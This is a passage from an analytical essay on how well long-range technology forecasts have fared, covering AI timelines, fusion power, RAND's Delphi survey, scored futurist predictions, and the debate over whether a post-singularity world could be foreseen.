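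Armstrong and Sotala cite this research as evidence that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in it. The planning fallacy could explain why AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, but so could a tendency for optimists to join the field. The planning fallacy also fits recent years badly, since it should make milestones arrive later than experts expect, and Todd found that they arrived earlier.

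Money and reputation could have a similar effect. Armstrong and Sotala describe the suspicion that researchers say "15 to 25 years" because it is soon enough to make their work seem important, but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. People who are neither AI researchers nor futurists have no such careers to protect, and in Armstrong's corrected figures they were much less likely than AGI researchers to choose dates in roughly this range. That fits both the suspicion and sincere optimism. To tell these apart, one could compare what researchers write in grant applications with what they say anonymously, or with the dates they are willing to bet on.

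Technology executives' forecasts are now often short enough to check within a few years. A commenter on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) strongly suspects these executives of moving their dates so that the breakthrough always stays equally far away. Hassabis doesn't fit this pattern, because his date has been coming closer.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, attributes such forecasts to hope. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, he wrote that he distrusts anyone who expects the biggest event in history to happen within their own lifetime. He joked that the singularity is "10 years away ... and always will be", though he thought human-level AI was centuries off. Hope is a plausible motive, but forecasters' own life expectancies explain few of the dates they predict.

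There is better evidence that people mostly publish the boldest claims, because AI Impacts found earlier dates in public statements than in surveys of similar people. But most of the surveys up to 2019 also put AI about forty years away, so selective publication can't be the whole explanation.

People may also change the target. Computer scientists have an old joke that AI is whatever machines can't do yet. After Deep Blue, few researchers still considered chess the core of human intelligence, and when GPT-4.5 met Turing's target, most people didn't conclude that human-level AI had arrived. If forecasters replace each target that machines reach with a harder one, the forecast can stay thirty years away while machines steadily improve.

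Changing the target is sometimes justified, as with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. But a changed target doesn't explain why Simon's 1960 forecast failed, because his target is close to the one still used in surveys. Forecasters can also make a target *easier* after the fact. The essay that criticises Musk accuses Kurzweil of finding ways to call his failed predictions "essentially correct".

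### Many forecasts of one event

We would need the same people to give probabilities for the same fixed dates every year, using the same definition, to tell whether a forecast that stays thirty years away is reasonable or just a bad habit. A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard rate will lower his probability of AI by 2030 after each year without it, while someone who says "thirty years" out of habit may give 2030 the same chance as he did a decade ago.

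Augenblick and Rabin (2019) provide a statistical test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They show that a reasonable person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as the person becomes more certain. For a yes-or-no question, one can measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). In the 2030 example, the forecaster's probability changes by 42.5 percentage points between 1993 and 2023 whether or not AI arrives, which is a movement of 0.425², or 0.18. His uncertainty also falls by 0.18, from 0.24 to an average of 0.06.

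Suppose someone's probability for 2030 rises from 20% to 60% when an impressive model comes out, then falls back to 20% when the excitement fades. His forecast has moved by 0.32 (the sum of the squared changes), but he is no more certain than before. Doing this once could be bad luck, but if he does it repeatedly, he is probably overreacting to news.

This test can reveal badly managed beliefs, but a consistent forecaster may still have the wrong hazard rate. Checking the rate requires outcomes, and forecasts of human-level AI provide very few. Suppose that in 1990 ten people each gave it an even chance of arriving by 2020. If those odds were right, all ten would still be wrong together half the time, because they were predicting the same event. Had they each predicted a separate, independent event with even odds, all ten would be wrong only once in 1,024 times.

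Forecasts made at different times also overlap. The thirty years from 1960 and the thirty years from 1961 have 29 years in common, so with a constant hazard rate there is a 49% chance that both pass without AI, rather than the 25% for two periods that don't overlap. Only two and a third separate thirty-year periods fit between 1956 and 2026, so however many people forecast AI in thirty years then, their failures amount to little more than two independent trials. More trials have to come from forecasts of other technologies, such as nuclear fusion.

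## How have thirty-year forecasts of other technologies turned out?

Most long-range forecasts of technology have been too optimistic, although those about computers and communication have been much more accurate than the rest. Forecasts about nuclear fusion, the technology people most often call "always thirty years away", have been among the least accurate.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, releasing the energy that makes the sun shine. Governments have been trying to generate electricity from it since the 1950s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades.

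The table compares his forecast with later ones. The 1964 date comes from a survey of experts that Gordon and Helmer (1964) ran for the RAND Corporation and described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. The last two rows come from statements that Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*

| Year | Forecaster | What would happen | Arrival date | Distance in years |
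|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled release of fusion energy | 1975 | 20 |
| 1964 | RAND's science panel (median) | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 22 |
| 1976 | US government plan, largest useful budget | Demonstration power plant | 1990 | 14 |
| 1976 | The same plan, moderate budget | Demonstration power plant | 2005 | 29 |
| 1980 | US law | Demonstration power plant | About 2000 | 20 |
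| 2012 | European roadmap | Fusion electricity | 2050 | 38 |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant running | 2040 | 19 |

By late 2026, the first five forecast dates had passed and nobody had built a fusion power plant. Only one of the seven forecast intervals is close to thirty years. Twenty years was more common, as it was among the AI pioneers.

Current plans for fusion power vary widely. Helion, an American start-up, has promised to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and its competitor Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power plant for the early 2030s. According to IDTechEx, a market-research firm, many of the leading start-ups are aiming for 2035. ITER, the international experiment under construction in France, won't generate electricity, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of experiments with its intended fuel from 2035 to 2039.

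Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls that the predicted wait for a reactor grew during his sixty years around the field, rather than staying at thirty years. He writes that it was ten years when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty when they were twenty, and thirty when they were thirty. The wait grows the same way under Gott's rule. The dates in the table don't fit this pattern very well, since forecasters were already saying "twenty years" when the programmes had barely begun.

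Takeda and colleagues tested the joke by plotting distance against year of publication for 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. As with the AI forecasts, a slope of 0 means a receding date and −1 a fixed one. They got −0.25 for the first plant to supply a grid and −0.43 for the first commercial plant, neither significantly different from 0. Their figures also imply that the first slope is nearly four standard errors from −1 and the second just under two. Statisticians usually consider a gap of more than two standard errors too large to blame on chance. So the forecast date of the first plant to supply a grid has receded, though perhaps a little more slowly than the joke implies.

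Curves fit the data better than straight lines. On these, pessimism peaked in 2006 for the first plant, at 29 years, and in 2001 for commercial power, at 53. The curve for the first plant gives these distances:

| Year | Distance in years | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that "always 30 years away" is technically wrong. They are right about the number, but the distance shrank by only a year and a half in thirty years, so the predicted arrival date moved back by more than 28 years. The date held steady only in the last decade. The 1993 figure is also very uncertain, because the collection contains just one statement about the first plant from before 2000. That statement, from 1989, says that fusion *was* ten or twenty years away, so it seems to recall an earlier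 expectation rather than make a new forecast.

A bigger problem is that 11 of the 26 statements about commercial power repeat some version of the joke. One comes from a book that mentions the idea that fusion is always fifty years away in order to dispel it, but the data include it as a fifty-year forecast. Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who quotes such a number probably shares the sentiment, which can't be true of that book. Without the jokes, the slope for commercial power is about −0.6, but the remaining 15 statements are too few to tell a receding date from a fixed one.

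The number of years in the fusion jokes has changed. It was 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 on. Taken literally, the joke put commercial fusion in 2046 when told in 1996, in 2061 when told in 2011, and in 2051 when told in 2021. Although the joke is that the date always recedes, the date it implied was only five years later in 2021 than in 1996.

Takeda has since repeated his result in Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, which identifies him as chief strategist of a fusion start-up. That job gives him a reason to prefer the hopeful reading, though it doesn't make his numbers wrong.

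### Was it the money?

Another contributor to the Gizmodo article says that fusion will progress in proportion to its funding. The best evidence for this view is a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, which covered five levels of spending. The planners expected a demonstration plant to run by 1990 at the highest level, and by 1993, 1998 and 2005 at the next three. They warned that there might never be one at the lowest level, where funding stayed roughly constant.

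Congress never paid for the faster schedules. By the late 1990s the American budget for this kind of fusion, adjusted for inflation, was less than half of what it had been when the planners made their forecasts. Four of their five forecasts depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so only the fifth, "perhaps never", has been tested, and it has been right so far.

But a shortage of money can't explain why Bhabha's two-decade forecast failed, because its deadline passed in 1975, before the cuts. Some of the machines that were built also performed worse than their designers had hoped. Princeton's large test reactor, a central part of the 1976 plan, was supposed to produce as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel. It reached about a quarter of that in 1994, and its European counterpart reached about two-thirds in 1997. ITER has cost its members tens of billions of dollars and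 is more than a decade late.

Spaceflight shows the effect of funding more clearly. RAND's space panel expected people to land on the moon between 1968 and 1970, and the first landing was in 1969. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space experts agreed closely about the near future, and attributed this to the firm timetable the experts were working to. The panel also expected a permanent moon base by 1984, but nobody funded one and there still isn't one.

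RAND also asked its weapons panel for dates with and without a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. These were only opinions, but they suggest that a forecast date depends heavily on the funding it assumes. For fusion, a lack of money probably explains much of the delay since 1980. Nobody can say how much, because the physics also turned out to be harder than expected during those years.

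### RAND's experts and the machine with a high IQ

The 1964 survey was the first published study to use the *Delphi method*, which RAND's researchers had designed to keep the most forceful people in a meeting from deciding its outcome. Experts fill in questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. The organisers summarise the answers, ask people who gave extreme ones for their reasons, and pass those reasons on to everyone before the next round.

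Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered, about half were RAND staff or consultants. Each of the six panels went through four rounds, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round. For most of the inventions, panel members gave the year by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, and the panel's forecast was the median of those years.

The organisers asked the automation panel when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test, printed in English and possibly with diagrams, and score above 150. They had first asked more vaguely about a machine's intelligence, and at least a quarter of the panel had answered "never". Once they specified the test, the experts' answers were much closer together. In the last round the median was 1990, 26 years ahead, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000.

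In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard IQ test and estimated its score at 155, but it couldn't attempt the parts that used pictures. Even if that result counts as meeting the forecast, it came 33 years after the panel's median date and 23 years after the end of its middle range.

Several panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident of an event, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for even odds. At that ratio, the experts would have been 90% confident of fusion power by about 2004 and of the high-IQ machine by about 2011, but neither had arrived by then. If they had assumed a constant hazard rate with the same medians, their 90% dates would have been 2037 and 2050. The experts' medians were too early, and they also underestimated the uncertainty in their forecasts.

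Panel members disagreed a good deal. When a panel's median forecast for an event was thirty years ahead, the middle half of its answers typically ran from twenty to fifty years.

The population panel did no better, expecting 5.1 billion people in 2000 when the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Von Foerster's doomsday formula, which demographers had ridiculed four years before the panel's forecast, gives 6.9 billion for that year, slightly closer to the actual number.

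Theodore Gordon looked back at the survey decades later in *The Delphi Method* (2016). He gives 13 examples of successful forecasts, including organ transplants, central data banks and automatic translation, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future* (Bauman 2020), a short article for RAND, gives a similar mix of successes and misses.

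These lists don't measure how often the forecasts were right. Gordon calls his review cursory, and he seems to have checked whether the predicted developments happened rather than when. The panel expected automatic translators between 1971 and 1975, but few people found machine translation useful before the 2000s. The oral contraceptive, which he counts as a success, was already on sale in the United States in 1960, though the panel had in mind simple, cheap birth control more generally.

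### What happens when people keep score

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this measure. The experts gave the best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and some of the worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

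This scoring rule is strict. If seven judges rate a forecast 2 ("Okay") and one rates it 3 ("Not yet"), the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though all but one of the judges thought it had come true. A majority vote might have counted noticeably more forecasts as correct.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims on their list of 100 innovations. Their meaning is unclear, because each claim was only that one could find a responsible person who thought the innovation very likely. Muehlhauser takes them to be forecasting that 90 to 95 of the innovations would happen. His best evidence is a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they should have thought the original 100 likelier than that. On this reading they were grossly overconfident, and it is hard to find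 one on which they weren't overconfident at all.

Accuracy varied a great deal by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. He thinks this was because computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and the trend continued. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Those forecasts were quite accurate overall, but the ones about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than the ones about physical effects.

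Other scores depend even more on who is grading and how:

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 33 | Eight experts | About 45% accurate |
| Japan's first national Delphi survey, 1971 | Up to 30 | Experts, about twenty years later | Under a third fully realised, about two-thirds if partial successes count |
| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2009 | 10 | Kurzweil | 78% "entirely correct", 86% with "essentially correct" |
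| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2009 | 10 | Volunteers | A little over 40% true or weakly true |
| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2019 | 20 | Volunteers | More than half clearly false |

Stuart Armstrong, who also analysed the early AI forecasts, organised the volunteers. They judged about half as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be correct as he did. Their two rounds of grading also suggest that his twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones, even though most of his predictions concerned computing, the field in which Kahn and Wiener had done best.

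Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle* describes how researchers went back to the people who had contributed to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy commissioned scores for the forecasts of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Karnofsky chose them because they were the three most famous science-fiction writers, rather than because their forecasts were famous. This helps to avoid the common bias in which people tend to quote either brilliant or silly forecasts, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works.

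In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence and largely gave up. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964, for example, was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true on time if wide access means thousands of people, but was decades too early if it means billions. He makes the same complaint about RAND's "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which is a little unfair because that phrase comes from the survey's summary, and the question itself specified an IQ score of 150.

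Graders have to use their judgment even when a forecast is precise. One of Muehlhauser's examples of a clear forecast, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million in 2000. The actual figure was about 370. One grader could call this wrong and another impressively close for a forecast made 28 years ahead.

Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a score of 50% could mean that they forecast badly or that they knew how uncertain they were. The difficulty of the forecasts is also hard to judge. Anyone can score well by predicting near-certainties, and hardly anyone asked ordinary people the same questions at the time for comparison. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of a random guess convincing. It isn't clear what would count as a random guess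 about the year fusion will arrive.

Forecasters also have little reason to check whether they were right. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), professional futurists explain that their forecasts often belong to the client, changing conditions soon make them obsolete, and clients act long before the outcome is known. These are sensible reasons for a consultant not to check, but they leave everyone else with very little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

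The most careful test of long-range forecasts so far concerns politics. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for precise probabilities, some for events up to 25 years away. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Nobody has published a comparable test for technology.

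### Things that came sooner than expected

Some inventions surprised even the people who made them. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* claims that people were still saying "fifty years" two years before both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. It cites no sources for this, and the two stories aren't equally well supported.

Wilbur Wright's forecast about flight is fairly well documented. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider trials, he had told his brother Orville that men wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wright was recalling the remark seven years later, however, and other accounts have him saying a thousand years. He was probably expressing gloom more than making a considered forecast.

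The nuclear story is weaker. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky attributed the fifty years to the physicist Enrico Fermi, but admitted that he hadn't kept the reference. A different remark by Fermi is better documented. Leo Szilard, another physicist, recalled that early in 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. Fermi's own team produced one in December 1942. This doesn't show that Fermi misjudged the odds, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

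Forecasts about the game of Go are better documented, because journalists recorded them at the time. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed perhaps ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about two years after Coulom's guess.

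People tell these stories because the outcomes were surprising, so the stories can't show how often technology comes early. A list of forecasts drawn up beforehand is a better place to look for early arrivals, and RAND's has at least one. The automation panel expected people to receive newspapers at home by a sort of remote facsimile between 2000 and 2010. Readers were getting newspapers over the web by the mid-1990s, though they mostly didn't print them. That is a modest surprise compared with the delays to fusion and the high-IQ machine.

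Yudkowsky thinks people can sometimes foresee that an invention will come, but can almost never tell when until it is about two years away. The moon landing is a counterexample, since experts had the date right five or six years ahead, and so are many forecasts of cheaper computers. In those cases, though, engineers either had a funded plan or were extending a well-established trend. His rule works better for inventions that nobody yet knows how to make.

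### Choosing a comparison

A 2026 prediction of human-level AI by 2059 would cover the same 33-year span as Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. If it is like their average forecast, it has about a 45% chance of coming true, and if it is like their forecasts about computers, about 80%. If it is like the 1955 forecast of fusion power, the chance is much lower. The record doesn't show which comparison to use.

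Fusion is a biased choice, because it became a standard comparison by being late. Technologies that experts dated correctly, as RAND's did with communication satellites, are less likely to be chosen. Fusion research is also slow for reasons that apply less to software. A new reactor can take well over a decade to build, while an AI developer can train and test many models in that time and copy a successful one almost for free. And if a shortage of money held fusion back after 1980, its delays are weaker evidence about AI, on which companies have been spending more every year.

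The successful forecasts about computing were mostly about machines becoming cheaper, faster and more common, so their success doesn't necessarily make computing the right comparison for AI. Among AI forecasts, they most resemble Moravec's dates for hardware, which also did well. The high-IQ machine was a forecast about computers too, and it was more than thirty years late. Programmers in 1964 didn't know how to write the software, and cheaper computers alone didn't solve that problem.

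One could instead compare AI forecasts only with earlier AI forecasts. Muehlhauser has encountered the argument that people should discount the field's current promises because it has repeatedly promised too much. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts support this. But Todd found that most forecasters, including AI experts, have recently underestimated progress, so someone who used only recent forecasts would expect faster progress than forecasters predict. The recent forecasts mostly covered the next year or two, though, while the old failed ones covered the next twenty.

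Comparing each part of an AI forecast with past forecasts is more useful than asking which technology AI resembles as a whole. The price of computation is a trend like those that Kahn and Wiener extended successfully. Future budgets depend on decisions, as they did for fusion and the moon. Whether present methods will be enough for human-level AI is closer to the question Fermi faced in 1939, when he knew what a chain reaction would require but not whether uranium would provide it.

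## Would the world after the transition be impossible to foresee?

Vernor Vinge predicted when superhuman minds would probably arrive, but he thought people could know almost nothing about the world they would create. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview, Kelly (1995) asked him what "singularity" meant for a culture. Vinge answered that he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in 1998, critics attacked this claim more often than any other.

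### Two premises and a wall

Vinge's premises are that minds greater than human will drive events once they exist, and that a mind can't predict what a much greater mind will do. If both are true, nobody today can foresee what will happen once the greater minds are in charge.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to run into this problem. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said they had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now found that even their most careful extrapolations soon led to a future they could not know. This is evidence of what novelists found hard to write, but a forecaster needs much less detail than a novelist, who has to supply characters, scenes and dialogue.

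More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use. If you brought Mark Twain to 1997, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that the singularity, unlike past inventions, would leave people in the goldfish's position.

Vinge also distinguished *weak superhumanity*, which is thinking as a person does but faster, from *strong superhumanity*, which is thinking better as well as faster. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would get through about 19,000 years of thought in a week. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected it to communicate far faster than speech allows,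 to copy and merge parts of itself, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem.

The second premise is plausible only for strong superhumanity. Other people could follow the thoughts of a very fast human mind if they had the time, so we would fall behind it but could still understand it. Someone who knew it well might predict some of its decisions, as one can with a friend who has had a long time to think. Vinge argued similarly, in one of the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) collected, that a copy of a human brain running on a faster computer would look superhuman from outside but would not become much greater within itself.

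### Would greater minds drive everything?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented on Vinge's idea, doubted the first premise. He pointed out that Richard Feynman, one of the cleverest physicists of his century, never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may not want to control every part of other people's lives, or be able to. People and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superintelligent machines likewise wanted something people don't use, large parts of human life could go on as before and be about as predictable.

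Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he worried that some second- and third-rate superhumans would be stuck on Earth with us. Another worry is that a greater mind could make our future hard to foresee without taking any interest in us. People have never governed bacteria and mostly ignore them, yet antibiotics and sewage works have changed the conditions in which many of them live.

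Max More accepted that superintelligence might appear suddenly but expected its effects to be gradual. To change the world, he argued, a superintelligence would need money, experimental results and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. If so, much of the change in the early years would happen through markets and institutions that people already understand fairly well. More admitted that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. Vinge, answering a similar point from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, thought such beings would soon build their own infrastructure. So More's objection gets weaker the further ahead one looks.

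### What the goldfish lacks

Robin Hanson mainly objected to the second premise. He thought it was a mistake to place all minds on a single scale, with each one unable to understand those far above it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and systems that can express only a few. A goldfish can't understand us because it can't handle abstract ideas at all. Since people can handle them, Hanson saw no reason why someone couldn't explain a greater mind's concepts to us, or why we couldn't develop them ourselves. He noted how much physicists had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

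Damien Sullivan made the same point by comparing machines. A computer with 16 megabytes of memory can do far more in practice than one with four kilobytes, but both can run programs, which a wristwatch can't. Sullivan put people and superhuman minds in the same group as the two computers, though he admitted that if he was wrong, he might never know it.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and a milder view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than a person's, but rely on unconscious processes far larger and better than ours. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We can imagine it fairly easily, though we still couldn't predict decisions that depended on intuitions we don't have.

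Hanson and Sullivan show that people could probably understand a greater mind's ideas *in principle*, but not that we could do so in time to make a forecast. In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra assumed that a human-level machine would perform about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A person working through the same calculations with pencil and paper, at one a second, would need more than 300 million years to retrace a single second of the machine's thought. A summary would be much quicker to follow, but the machine might be the only one able to write it.

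The comparison with Twain also confuses understanding with foresight. Twain could have understood 1997 once he was there and somebody had explained it to him, but he couldn't have described it in 1897. Even if Hanson is right that we are more like Twain than the goldfish, we might still be unable to foresee the world after the singularity. Vinge himself didn't always expect to find the future incomprehensible. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return trip through time, he chose to go fifty years ahead and thought he might bring back profitable information.

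Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, accepted that we might be like insects to a greater mind, but argued that insects don't need to understand people to deal with them. Their working model of the world covers people well enough for many of their purposes. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. Finney concluded that we might predict the parts of a greater mind's behaviour that are simple enough for us to describe, while missing nearly all of its mental life.

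This is a good answer to the claim that the world would be "completely unknowable", but it isn't very reassuring. Insects evolved their model over millions of years, as those that reacted badly to large animals left fewer descendants, but people have no such history with superintelligence. Insects also can't predict much of what decides their fate. For example, a butterfly may avoid every net but can't anticipate that the farmer will plough the meadow next week.

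### A wall or a fog

Unpredictability, one of Nick Bostrom's three claims about the singularity, is the claim that the world afterwards is impossible to know, not just unknown. He considered it a very strong claim for that reason. If it were true, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we couldn't anticipate how our actions now would affect the result.

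This doesn't refute the claim, since the world might be that discouraging, but it does show that Vinge couldn't hold the strong version and also give advice. Vinge wrote in 1993 that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people are free to set the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. His comparison counts against the idea that nothing about the future can be foreseen. Nobody can predict where each lump of snow in an avalanche will stop, but everyone knows it will go downhill, and ski resorts deliberately set off small avalanches to prevent large ones.

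Hanson thought that our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities", with no sharp edge. He had defended this view in July 1998 against Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, who thought it impossible to assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might take unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson asked whether Clemmensen meant only that he hadn't yet thought of a way to do it himself. Physicists can calculate the temperature of a black hole, even though most people can't.

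Clemmensen replied that he could look up the temperature of a black hole, or ask an expert and check the reasoning, but that there was no literature on what motivates a superintelligence and no expert to ask. Hanson answered that people can express only a tiny part of what they know as equations, and that most knowledge doesn't stop applying at a set date. Someone who understands banking today knows something relevant to banking after a singularity, if banking still exists. He added that people already knew more about 2098 than people had in 1898, and would probably know more again in ten years. He could find no date beyond which this gradually improving knowledge dropped to nothing.

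Hanson also offered his own paper, which used mathematics to derive predictions about life after a singularity. Clemmensen enjoyed it, but objected that it started from reasonable yet unsupported assumptions about how superintelligences would be built and what they would want. I think both were partly right in this exchange.

 Hanson showed that one can reason about the subject, and Clemmensen found the assumption on which most of that reasoning depends.

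Nielsen added that "unpredictable" can't just mean "uncertain". Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the polls could give a Clinton win a high probability. Calling the future completely unpredictable would mean considering every possible future equally likely, which Nielsen found ridiculous.

Anders Sandberg made the more practical complaint that many discussions of the singularity ended as soon as somebody said that nobody could predict anything about it, much as some religious discussions end with "It is the Will of God". Hanson said that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for even trying, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge replied only that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly. Sandberg's complaint does not show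 that the claim is false, since a true claim can also discourage people from thinking. But if people stop trying to make predictions because they hear that prediction is impossible, their lack of success is no evidence that the claim is true.

The closest thing to outside evidence was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. In 1995 Vinge told Kelly he was increasingly drawn to the explanation that these civilisations had become too weird for us to interact with. In 1998 Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

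### "Qualitatively less understandable"

Hanson found it hard to object once Vinge retreated to saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson said most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for a billion years, we may find their world very difficult to envision. Vinge's view was radical because he expected the same change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

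Hanson therefore asked why the transition should happen so fast. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in growth. Finney suggested that computers might make little difference until their total power rivaled that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even if computers then dominated the economy, and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double only every two years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but perhaps too slow for the transition Vinge described.

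Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hanson had conceded more than he realised. He argued that someone who accepts that the world will be unrecognisable in a billion years already believes in the change and merely expects it at a comfortable speed. Once machines can think much faster than people, a billion years of thought needn't take a billion years. This is a fair reply if thinking is what limits progress. But if progress also depends on experiments, construction and other people's consent, as More expected, faster thought shortens only part of the process.

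The milder claim that Vinge settled on is much easier to defend, but it no longer implies that the world after the transition would be impossible to foresee. A subject can be harder to understand than any before it and still allow some useful predictions.

Vinge never quite gave up the stronger version. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. Orban's 2008 interview *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (More's tribute has the same title) quotes him as being more strongly in favour of the event horizon than most people, and he used the goldfish example again there.

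### Predicting the winner without the moves

In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version of Vinge's view with chess. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, so on this view you can't predict anything a superhuman mind will do. The first step is right, because if you could always name a grandmaster's next move, you could play as well as the grandmaster.

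Yudkowsky doesn't accept the conclusion, and in later essays he explained why. You can't predict a stronger player's moves, but you can predict that the stronger player will win. Chess players' *Elo ratings*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, make it possible to put a number on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

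where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose a grandmaster rated 2,500 plays a casual club player rated 1,200. The gap is 1,300 points, and 10^(−1300/400) is about 0.00056, so

E = 1 / 1.00056 ≈ 0.999

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 |
| 800 | 0.990 |
| 1,300 | 0.999 |

At a gap of 1,300 points, the club player can expect about one draw in 900 games, though this is a rough estimate because players this far apart seldom meet in serious games. Even if the club player could guess each of the grandmaster's moves half the time, which is generous, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The club player can therefore predict the result with near certainty, despite having almost no chance of predicting the moves that lead to it.

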